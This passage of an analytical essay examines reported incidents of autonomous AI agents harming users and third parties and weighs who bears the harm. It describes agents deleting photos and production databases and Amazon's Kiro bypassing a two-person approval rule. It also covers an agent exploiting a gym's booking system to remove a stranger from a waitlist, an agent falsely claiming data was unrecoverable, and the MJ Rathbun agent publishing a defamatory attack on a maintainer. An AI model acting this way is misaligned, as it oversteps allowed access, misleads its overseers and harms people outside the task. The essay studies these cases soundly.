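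The only evidence for all of this is Davidov's own account. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, calls the deletion alleged and cites only the NDTV report. It lists his wife and family, as well as Davidov, among the people harmed.

In *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, Landymore quotes Davidov as saying that the folder held everything his wife had taken on her camera over 15 years, including photos of their children, friends' weddings and travel. Yue could choose to risk her own inbox, but these pictures belonged to Davidov's wife, or at most to the couple, so the choice wasn't his alone. Neither report mentions whether his wife had agreed to let an agent use her computer.

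People who live together often take small risks with each other's things. If Davidov had moved a box of photo albums to the attic, he would have exposed them to damp and mice, but few people would say he needed written permission. His wife may well have been happy for him to tidy her desktop. If he had done it by hand, a file deleted by mistake would probably have stayed in the Trash, where she could find it. Her consent to that wouldn't obviously extend to a tool that could erase the whole folder at once. He could also have asked her, since people who live together have little excuse for guessing what the other would say about a choice that affects them both.

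Davidov said that his wife forgave him before he had found a way to recover the photographs. Her forgiveness is poor evidence that she would have agreed to the risk beforehand, since people forgive things that others had no right to do. He had strong reasons of his own to be careful, because a large share of the harm would have fallen on him too, but that didn't give him the right to decide for both of them.

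### Company databases

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the business-software industry. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. On the ninth day the agent deleted the live database that the finished app would use. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

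Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But these were only instructions, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used a single database for testing and live data, which SaaStr admits it hadn't expected. Lemkin had therefore left the agent able to delete live records that he had forbidden it to touch.

After the deletion, the agent produced a message falsely stating that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the records manually, while the magazine Fast Company, as quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI's false statements would not have prevented the deletion, but he would have challenged the message about recovery.

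Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion Lemkin reported and called it "unacceptable". According to SFist (2025), he also offered a refund. The AI Incident Database lists the end users of SaaStr's database among those harmed, but none of these accounts describes a particular loss to them. Executives probably don't notice when their details briefly disappear from someone else's contact list. The argument from property still holds here, mostly because the app was unfinished and few people can have depended on it.

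Car-rental firms depend on PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. A coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a little over thirty hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

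The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's company had given it a routine task in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing. The agent hit a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do this it needed a token (a string of characters that works like a password), and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete storage at Railway, the company hosting the data. Crane says nothing warned him of this. One request erased the live data in nine seconds, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

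Crane says he had permitted much less than this. The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't asked for. Crane emphasizes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will generate a plausible explanation on request whether or not it is correct. The false message about Lemkin's data shows how unreliable such text can be.

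Railway has confirmed the deletion, according to a daily.dev summary of its post, and later recovered the data. The account of what Crane's customers went through rests mainly on his word. He was angry with Railway and Cursor and had contacted a lawyer, so he had a reason to stress the damage. But the basic effect is hard to doubt, since a rental firm that loses its bookings will have trouble handing over cars.

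Crane restored a backup that was three months old, so every reservation made since then was missing. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment system was still charging them.

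Railway recovered the data too late to help that Saturday. A family photograph loses no value if it is missing for a few days, but a reservation restored after the customer has left the counter is of little use. The interruption was a large part of the harm to PocketOS's customers, and restoring the data could not undo it.

The argument from property fails here. The rental firms had paid PocketOS to keep their records available, so they lost something the company owed them. The people at the counter had booked with a rental firm, and most had probably never heard of PocketOS or its coding agent.

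### An outage at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, so a mistake there can affect far more people. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while working on a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and an AWS service in mainland China went offline for about thirteen hours. Huang adds that the agent's fix was to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment.

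Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. It has blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and has said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending. If only Cost Explorer went down, customers' own websites and databases would have kept running, and the harm would have been much milder than the phrase "AWS outage" implies.

Amazon's explanation matters for judging the model, but the decision to grant autonomy is still at issue. If somebody lets an agent work alone with more access than anyone intended, the misconfigured access is part of what went wrong with that decision.

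The engineer also had less freedom to choose than Yue did. Huang reports that Amazon had set its engineers a target for using the tool a few weeks earlier, so the decision was partly the company's. AWS's customers had no part in it. As Wang and colleagues point out, the people cut off from the service had never dealt with the agent, whereas Lemkin could at least see what his agent had done.

### Did the customers agree?

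A defender of these companies could answer that the customers did agree, since rental firms accepted PocketOS's terms and AWS's customers accepted Amazon's. All suppliers fail sometimes, and a tired engineer can delete a database without AI. Customers don't expect a say in which tools a supplier's engineers use, and those who think a supplier careless can switch to another.

Much of this is right. A company that needed every customer's approval before changing how its engineers worked would rarely change anything. That might hurt its customers too, since agents can make software cheaper or fix its bugs sooner.

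But accepting a supplier's terms does not mean accepting this particular risk. Some of Crane's customers had subscribed for five years, so they signed up around 2021, before coding agents like this one existed. The defence works better for those who had joined within the last 90 days, but even they couldn't have known about the token, because Crane himself didn't know what it could do.

Huang argues that the further a human decision is from what an agent eventually does, the less sense it makes to say the human authorised the result. Crane had authorised work on a test system, but the agent deleted a database. His customers had authorised only a subscription, so they were further from the result than he was.

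The freedom to leave protects customers less than it seems to. Crane writes that some of his customers "literally cannot operate" without his software, which would make switching hard. Customers also learn only after the damage that they have a reason to leave.

Competition could still protect customers in advance if they could tell careful suppliers from careless ones. Suppose a software company has 100 customers and would save 1,500 a year by letting its agent work without approvals, which would raise each customer's expected loss by 20. If customers could see the difference, each would pay up to 20 more for a careful supplier. That is 2,000 in total, so the company would do better to keep the approvals. If customers can't see how the company uses its agents, they will pay the same either way, and it gains 1,500 by dropping the approvals. (This leaves aside the company's own losses from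 a mistake, which for PocketOS were serious.)

The people who came to collect cars hadn't accepted any terms from PocketOS and had no subscription to cancel. At most they could choose another rental firm next time, but they had no way of knowing what software it used.

The defence shows that customers have no right to approve every setting, but not that the risk is the company's own to take. A warehouse may arrange its shelves as it likes, but it owes reasonable care to the people whose goods it stores. On that view, PocketOS could use a coding agent without asking anyone, provided it took precautions suited to what its customers stood to lose. Whether it did is debatable. It had written safety rules for the agent and used one of the most capable models then available, but the only recent backups it could restore by itself were in the same place as the data.

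### Other users' caution

When a software company gives autonomy to an agent that can reach its customers' data, one actor decides for many people. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, but as in the earlier case of the deleted manuscript, the harm does not depend on what other users do. Yue would still have lost her emails if every other OpenClaw user had kept the prompts on, and caution at other software companies couldn't have saved the rental firms' bookings.

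Customers of the same provider can share a weakness but suffer separate losses. Railway explained, in a post that Tom's Hardware quotes, that people who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion requested directly by software took effect at once. Before Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both, many of its customers may have been open to the same accident, but each stood to lose its own data. Railway's change protected all of them, which no single customer's caution could have done.

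The curse can still arise on a smaller scale, among people with access to the same data. Davidov and his wife could each have let an agent act freely on her computer, and only one of them had to decide to do so. A company may have dozens of engineers in that position. They presumably all want its systems to keep working, so they fit the model's assumption of a shared goal better than most users of AI agents do.

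Suppose five engineers are each deciding whether to let an agent make a change whose true value is −1. As in the earlier example, each has a 15.9% chance of misjudging it, and we assume they judge independently. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the chance that somebody does is 57.8%. If two must agree, it falls to about 18%.

Amazon's two-person rule is a safeguard of this kind, and a practical version of what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. It protects customers only if the agent can't bypass it. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro bypassed the rule using access inherited from a single engineer, so a second person never had the chance to object.

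## A gym waiting list and the review queues of open-source projects

Users have a reason to be more careful after their agent deletes their files, but not after it moves them up a waiting list, because the people who move down bear the loss.

Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian AI company, wanted places in his gym's morning classes, which fill up fast. He gave the job to an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found that the gym's booking software often didn't check whether a member was allowed to make a change, so the agent could book him into classes months before bookings were supposed to open.

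The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that Bird next asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the waiting list for a class later that week. Some time later, it replied that it had removed the person in first place to test whether the software would let it, and that Bird had moved from fourth to third. He told it to undo this, but it couldn't. The person would have to rejoin the list themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*. Bird then had the agent write an email to the software company about the flaw. None of these accounts mentions anyone telling the person who had lost their place.

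The evidence comes from Bird, whose own article, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, is milder than the later reports. He writes that the agent could cancel other members' reservations but doesn't mention that it removed anyone. The removal became widely known in August 2026, when the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported the agent's messages. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* notes that neither Anthropic nor the software's developer had commented, and suggests that some stories of this kind are marketing, since a story about an agent going too far also shows that the agent works. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the case to 30 April 2026 and keeps the word "reportedly" in its title.

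Engadget also wonders how Bird could have been more responsible, given that he only asked for a gym booking. That is a fair question about his first request, but the second was different, because nobody can go from fourth to first on a list unless the three people ahead move down or leave. A human assistant would probably have asked the gym and accepted a refusal.

Bird didn't tell the agent to remove anybody, though, as the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, stressed in a notice the day after the broadcaster's report. ASD (2026) recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially when they may involve other users or someone else's service. An approval prompt would have helped here only if it had made clear that a stranger would lose a place, but a cancellation command might contain only a reservation number.

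### Who gained from the removal

Suppose that four people are waiting, and that there is a 60% chance of at least one place opening up, 40% of at least two, 25% of at least three, and 15% of four. If the first person has to rejoin at the back, their chance of getting into the class falls from 60% to 15%. The second person's chance rises from 40% to 60%, the third's from 25% to 40%, and Bird's from 15% to 25%. The other three together gain the 45 percentage points that the first person loses, but Bird gets only 10 of them. The rest go to two people who had nothing to do with the move.

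Of the four people, only the one in first place had a claim to the next free spot. Adding up everyone's gains and losses leaves out that claim and shows no net harm, because the same number of people exercise either way. If more members' agents did the same, the list would stop recording who came first, and members would need their own agents just to keep their place.

Bird writes that broad permissions gave him power and "blast radius", and he still thinks they are worth granting. He held that power, but the damage in this case fell on a stranger. To his credit, he tried to reverse the removal, and reporting the flaw may have protected other members. A less scrupulous user could have kept quiet and gone to the class.

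One user was enough to cause this harm, but someone trying to move up a waiting list isn't judging what is good for everyone, so this is spillover rather than the unilateralist's curse.

### curl's security reports

Attention can also run short. Open-source projects publish their code and let anyone propose changes or report flaws. The maintainers who look after these projects, many of them volunteers, have to read what arrives.

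Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet, which has at least 20 billion installs according to The Stack's *curl takes security reports summer holiday*. In April 2019 curl began a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real security flaws. By 2025 the bounty was also attracting large numbers of false reports that people had generated with AI. A sample in the slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) includes a crash that never happened, supposedly caused by a function that doesn't exist.

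The bounty officially stopped on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called the closure an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the payments gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

The false reports then largely disappeared, but the total kept rising. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years. Around 15% or 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. It's hard to know how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty, because the models were also improving.

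Reports to curl kept increasing through 2026. Seven arrived in one April week, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, recorded that curl confirmed one of them. On one Thursday in May the project received eighteen, which according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* was as many as it used to get in two months. Later that month, Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) put the average at more than one a day, or four to five times the 2024 rate. In October about ten a day arrived for a stretch, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, describes spending most of a week sorting, fixing and dismissing them.

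When Stenberg ran what he called an unscientific poll on the social network Mastodon, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend.

Sending a report takes much less work than dealing with one. Stenberg's slides put the work at hours to days per issue, and better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them quickly. The slides also quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reading them would take 1,780 hours of an engineer's time, which Contrast Security prices at $128,000. A business that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the reading. If somebody scanned a volunteer project and sent in every finding, they would pay for the scan and the volunteers would have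 to do the reading.

Some people tell Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. He answers in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports are typically accurate, and that pretending a proven flaw doesn't exist would betray curl's users. Unlike the gym removal, an extra report can easily do more good than harm, because fixing a real flaw benefits an enormous number of people.

It also makes the problem harder to solve. In Shavell's terms, the trouble in 2025 was a lack of care, since people sent reports they hadn't checked, but in 2026 it is mostly the level of activity. Even if everyone checked their reports perfectly, curl would still receive more than its maintainers can comfortably handle.

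### Pasted text and agents acting alone

These counts measure how much people used AI, not how much autonomy they granted it. Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds of reports curl received over a few months in 2026 involved AI to some extent, which he can usually tell from the wording, length and detail. That would include reports from a researcher who used a model to test a suspicion, a person who copied a model's text into a form, and an agent that found a supposed flaw and submitted it without anyone looking. Only the last would involve granting autonomy, and the figures don't separate it from the others.

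Stenberg's complaints suggest that people still do much of the submitting. He says that in a good report, a human briefly explains the problem before attaching the full text, and it annoys him when the reporter has the AI write even that explanation. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that he blames humans more than AI for the problem. He also suspects that some people who contribute code to curl send long generated explanations because they don't understand the change "their agent produced for them".

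Someone who pastes in text without reading it provides little more oversight than someone who lets an agent submit alone. But they have to paste in each report themselves, which limits how many they can send in an evening. An agent acting alone has no such limit unless somebody sets one.

The clearest example of automated reporting at curl came at the project's request. In late October a maintainer applied to join OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source code. On 5 November an automated email arrived listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). curl's maintainers confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and decided three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and Stenberg points out that its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

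Unlike the person on Bird's waiting list, the maintainers had a say in this scan and could have declined it. However, Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found and reported the same flaws separately.

### When one more report matters

The harm from taking up maintainers' reading time is close to additive. If each report takes three hours to assess, ten reports take thirty, no matter who sends them. Delay works differently because each report also holds up the ones behind it.

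Suppose a project can assess ten reports a day on average and takes them in order. Reports arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest mathematical model of such a queue, with λ reports arriving per day and a capacity of μ per day, the average time from a report's arrival to a decision is

W = 1/(μ − λ).

An extra report increases the total waiting time of everyone in the queue. The sender's own wait is a fraction 1 − λ/μ of that increase, where λ is the rate at which reports arrive and μ is the rate at which the project can review them. This fraction is the share of the project's review capacity that is unused.

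| Reports per day (capacity 10) | Average time to a decision | Sender's share of the waiting an extra report adds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 50% |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 20% |
| 9 | 1 day | 10% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 5% |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 1% |

Delay grows steeply near capacity because maintainers have few idle hours to catch up after a bad day. At nine reports a day, an extra report adds ten days of waiting in total, one for its sender and nine spread across other people. As the queue gets busier, senders have less reason to hold back, even though holding back would help more. Someone whose agent does the reporting may not mind the wait at all.

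Now suppose one more user joins, whose agent sends a report every ten days. If the project was getting five a day, everyone's average wait rises by about six minutes. If it was getting 9.8 a day, the average doubles from five days to ten. (These are long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity would take years to settle at them. In practice the project would change its rules first.)

One user can make a large difference near the threshold, but that doesn't make the newcomer more responsible than the other users. If 99 users each send a report every ten days, the project gets 9.9 a day, and any one of them could halve the average delay by stopping, whether they have sent careful reports for years or installed an agent last week.

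Once arrivals exceed capacity, the backlog keeps growing and has no stable average. One user who files a report every ten days then adds about 37 reports to it over a year, which is less than four days of work, so the harm is again additive.

Each extra report may also be getting less valuable. etn.se's *New problem* describes projects receiving reports of the same flaw several days running, as different people run similar tools on the same code. The first report of a serious flaw may be worth days of a maintainer's time, but the fifth takes up time and adds very little. If the project keeps reports private, the fifth sender usually can't know that four others came first.

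### Rules that also stop careful people

curl first tried to single out the people causing the trouble. According to LWN, it made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Stenberg also tried banning people who used AI, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree, but not well enough.

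Only rules that apply to everyone remained. Ending the bounty also ended the reward for honest researchers. Then curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, a break announced in Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026). The form was closed to a researcher who had spent a week verifying a flaw as well as to someone who had pasted in a model's first answer. According to The Stack, customers who paid for support could still get help during the break, and people could still propose changes to the code.

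The closure also had a downside for curl's users. If reports had kept coming at one a day, and 15% of them were real, about five vulnerabilities would have waited up to a month longer for a fix. The closure may still have been the right decision, since exhausted maintainers miss things and sometimes quit.

Since 26 October, the curl project has required reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly and has kept its private channel for more serious ones. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that the flood of reports was the only reason for the change, and that all the key maintainers were strained and overloaded. Over 90% of submissions in recent years would not have been serious enough for the private channel under the new rule. Publishing them lets outsiders help with the work and lets a reporter check whether someone has already found the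 same flaw, but attackers can read them too. By mid-November, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, the project had received more than fifty reports this way and was struggling to find time to develop curl itself.

curl now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they use AI. The limit will hardly affect someone who fixes one bug a year, but it holds back a skilled and productive contributor as much as someone whose agent produces ten mediocre changes in an afternoon.

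A project could instead require a human contributor who understands each submission and can answer questions about it. That would address Stenberg's complaint more directly and restore the limit that human attention used to impose. A careful user could comply while still using an agent for most of the work. But curl's declaration form shows how easily people can get around a rule that depends on their honesty. Rejecting an agent's code can also have unpleasant results. One agent published an attack on a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib after he turned its code away.

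### Can one user spoil it for everyone?

curl's open channel for reports closed after many people flooded it and the maintainers decided how to respond. No single report closed it, so this wasn't the spoiling form of the curse, where one actor can block something good. The two are a bit alike, because everyone benefits from an open channel and careless use can close it. The maintainers' decision wasn't a case of the curse either, because they discussed October's change within the security team and were largely protecting their own time.

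A user can still affect others by sending the report that triggers a closure. Suppose a thousand people each have a 10% chance of sending a report in a given month, and the project closes its form if it gets 110 or more. The chance that the other 999 people send exactly 109, so that one more closes the form, is about 2.6%. If a closure would do 1,000 units of harm to other people, the extra report does 26 units of harm on average. With a limit of 150, the chance is about one in four million and the expected harm is negligible. When the expected number of reports is near the limit, a user therefore has a good reason to hold back an unimportant one, even though it will almost certainly not close the form.

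The ordinary form of the curse fits better on a smaller scale, when harmless code looks like a flaw. Suppose fifty people scan the code, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting it to the maintainers. There is a 92% chance that at least one of them will send a report, and one is enough to make the maintainers investigate. Many of these people presumably want curl to be secure, so the curse's assumption of a shared goal is reasonable too. If they all use the same model, though, the project will tend to get either no false alarms or many identical ones. Each false alarm wastes only a few hours of work, but a project as closely examined as curl has a lot of code that could trigger one.

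It usually takes many users to spoil a queue because each of them sends so little. But the 45 findings in Anthropic's email came from one sender, and assessing them at ten a day would take four and a half days. curl had asked for those findings, but a user could direct an agent at a smaller project that hadn't asked for any, and set no limit on what the agent submits. If that project has a single maintainer with a few free hours a week, one user may be enough to make them close the form to everybody.

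## The agent that published an attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh by name after he rejected a change it had submitted to Matplotlib. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which people download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers who reject an agent's code usually lose only the time they spent reading it. The main source for the incident is Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four blog posts about it.

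### The rejected change

The agent ran on OpenClaw and had its own account on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's volunteers manage its code. On 10 February it proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in a few places. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* has a copy of the opening comment, in which the agent cited speed gains of 24% and 36% taken from Matplotlib's own description of the task. Shambaugh had found the improvement, measured it and written it up as an exercise for beginners. He says this took longer than making the change himself would have.

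Shambaugh closed the proposal. *The AI agent that bit back*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that Matplotlib had just begun to require a human contact who takes responsibility for each contribution. Shambaugh also thought an exercise for bringing new people into the project would be wasted on an agent. The agent replied with a link to its article and the line "Judge the code, not the coder", which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

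The article was about 1,100 words long. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and looked up personal information about him. It accused him of hypocrisy because he had submitted speed improvements of his own, and it attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice. It also presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The dispute went viral and the maintainers locked the thread, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*. The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online.

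The article made one fair point, that Shambaugh's reason for closing the proposal wasn't a problem with the code. The maintainers decided only later that the speed gain depended too much on the machine to be worth having.

### The operator's account

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

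In a description that Shambaugh quotes, the operator says the agent was told to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and propose the fixes. It was also told to schedule its own checks for replies on GitHub, and to write a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment from somebody, the operator usually left the response up to it, answering with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

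The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it. The operator says their only reply, after the agent passed on the negative reaction, was "you should act more professional".

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which they can edit. In the version the operator shared, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. The file also had a rule against being an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator doesn't know when some of the more combative lines appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have written some of those lines itself.

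### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator directing or approving it. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the article or produced it in an ordinary chat session.

The best evidence against the last possibility is the agent's GitHub activity. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the article appeared eight hours into that period. The agent's two long posts also appeared too close together for a person to have researched and typed them. But this evidence does little to rule out a single message from the operator telling the agent to hit back, which, as Shambaugh notes, the operator could have sent at any time.

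He has other reasons for doubting that. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator wanted to cause trouble, and there was little reason to expect the article to go viral. The agent also posted a copy of its SOUL.md that matches the operator's version except for several missing lines at the end. The match is weak evidence, since the operator had access to the blog and could have arranged it.

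The operator's statement is also carelessly worded. As published, it includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the clauses on either side are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". Shambaugh takes the statement as a denial, but he had no record of the messages between the operator and the agent, which would settle the matter. The incident title in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) includes the word "allegedly".

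Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack hardly matters to victims, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce either way. It matters more for judging the operator. Someone who orders an attack has used a tool to harass a person, and would be to blame even if the agent had asked for approval at every step. The choice to grant autonomy is relevant only if the operator's account is roughly true.

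### Who bore the harm

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing his first post, so that people who came across the attack could also find his side. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked straight to its article. He worries about how a chatbot would interpret the article if a future employer used one to review his job application.

The lasting damage to the maintainer's reputation may be small. The story made him widely known as the injured party, and he thinks his reply has worked for now. But he was unusually well prepared. He knew how OpenClaw agents worked, so he could tell that the article didn't come from an obsessive stranger who might want to hurt him physically, and he had already had his personal details removed from data brokers' records. Somebody with less time or knowledge might not have been able to respond effectively.

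The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that quoted things Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI scrapers, and he guesses that a chatbot made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars took the article down and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised. This is Shambaugh's account, though the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* also mentions invented quotations in the coverage. Some readers took the withdrawal to mean that the original story was false, which harmed him further.

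The operator isn't responsible for Ars's failure to check its quotations, but Ars faced greater consequences. It had a reputation to lose, and it had to correct itself publicly in a statement that drew more than 1,300 comments. The operator lost almost nothing except, eventually, the experiment. After Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, its GitHub account became inactive.

### When nobody can find the owner

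Suppose an agent's expected harm is d to its own user and D to third parties. If t is the chance that someone identifies the user, and c is the fraction of D that the user then has to pay, the user's share of the harm is

s = (d + tcD) / (d + D).

If a user runs an agent on their own laptop under their own name, d might be 20, D 80, and t and c both 50%. The user then expects to bear 40 of the total harm of 100, or 40%. Moving the agent to an isolated machine with anonymous accounts might reduce d to zero and t to 2%. The total harm would fall to 80, but the user's expected loss would fall to 0.8, or 1% of the total. A self-interested user would then let the agent act alone for any benefit worth more than 0.8.

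Running an agent on an isolated machine is good security practice and prevents some harm. But it protects only the user from the agent, which gives the user less reason to supervise it. Anonymity also reduces the user's reasons to supervise, and it doesn't prevent any harm.

Larger damages could in theory make up for a small chance of identification, but few individuals could pay them. If victims could identify one operator in fifty, a court would have to award fifty times the harm to make a self-interested operator take all of it into account. Conscience still has some influence. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward voluntarily, but did so anonymously and with an apology that Shambaugh considered half-hearted.

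### Tracing an agent through its model

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to raise t. It first divides harm by whether the operator meant well. A well-meaning operator's agent may misread its goal, as when an agent told to retain customers finds that guilt-inducing messages work and starts harassing people. The operator may also have given it too broad an instruction, such as "resolve all complaints", or set it up badly in some other way, or outside content may redirect it. The paper sorts malicious uses by target: computer systems, individuals, groups, shared resources such as open-source projects, and other AI systems.

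The MJ Rathbun case could belong in either half. If the operator's account is true, the attack came from a badly supervised agent, and if it is false, the operator was harassing someone. The article looks the same in both cases, so a victim can't tell what happened without finding the operator and learning what they did.

The tracing method relies on most capable agents calling a model on a company's servers. The company logs every call with the account attached, but doesn't know which calls led to the harm a victim has seen. To find those calls, an authorised body such as the police or a website's abuse team puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. It then asks each model company to search its logs from around that time for the signal. A match identifies the account, and the company can warn its holder, suspend it or hand over details under legal process.

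If the operator isn't hiding, the signal can be a made-up reference code. In the tests, the model company could recover every code that reached the model. Some codes were lost when software condensed a web page before passing it to the model, but the best-placed ones still got through more than 60% of the time.

An operator who wants to hide can use software to rewrite all text before the model sees it, which destroys any code hidden in it. The paper therefore uses features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. The authority secretly picks several from a long list and works them into the text, and the company looks for sessions that contain most of them. With five features, the detection rates were as follows.

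| What the agent reads | No evasion | Operator's software rephrases everything | Operator's software alters every feature on the list | Unmarked sessions that match by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In conversations, an operator who knows the list of features can usually escape detection by rewriting the text. Using nine features instead of five raises detection to about 85% even against such an operator. The rewriting also removes more than a quarter of the names and numbers the agent might need. An operator could instead discard every conversation that looks marked, but at one setting this also discarded 84% of the ordinary ones.

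A low error rate can still produce many false matches. If there were 10,000 other conversations at the same moment, a 1.5% error rate would flag about 150 innocent ones along with the right one. The method therefore produces a list for people to investigate, and a company that suspended every account on it would itself do a lot of harm. The tests were also fairly artificial because a language model wrote the conversations, and the error rate for hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

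The simple version might well have worked on MJ Rathbun. The agent regularly checked GitHub for replies, so GitHub's abuse team could have put a reference code in a reply. Switching between companies wouldn't have protected the operator if every company had searched its logs for the code. The method fails if a company refuses to take part or if the operator runs the model on their own hardware. Shambaugh expects the models people can run at home to keep improving.

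Shambaugh describes finding the owner of such an agent as impossible in practice, which may be too strong. *Who Owns This Agent?* accepts that investigators can already trace individual cases by combining platform records, payments and legal process, but warns that they can't do this for thousands of incidents. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

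### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society compare AI systems to animals in medieval English law. They sort the systems by risk and by whether anyone answers for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner, such as a city's advice chatbot, is a Pomeranian. A system that ranks emergency patients is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner who can pay. Low-risk systems that nobody answers for are foxes, which people mostly tolerate, and high-risk ones are wolves. Medieval England exterminated its wolves, and while the researchers don't necessarily go that far, they want regulation to keep such systems away from anything dangerous.

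Under this scheme, MJ Rathbun was probably a fox when it arrived at Matplotlib, because a program that suggests small code changes doesn't look dangerous and nobody knew who ran it. But it had an owner all along, so it was closer to a dog without a collar. Its risk was also hard to judge in advance, because the harm came from its blog rather than its code.

Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that would identify an agent's owner and permissions. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would leave the tag off, so tags would matter most if websites turned away untagged agents. Even then, an agent could pose as a person. Matplotlib already had a similar rule, which required a responsible human contact. The rule kept the agent's code out, but it couldn't stop the agent from publishing on its own site.

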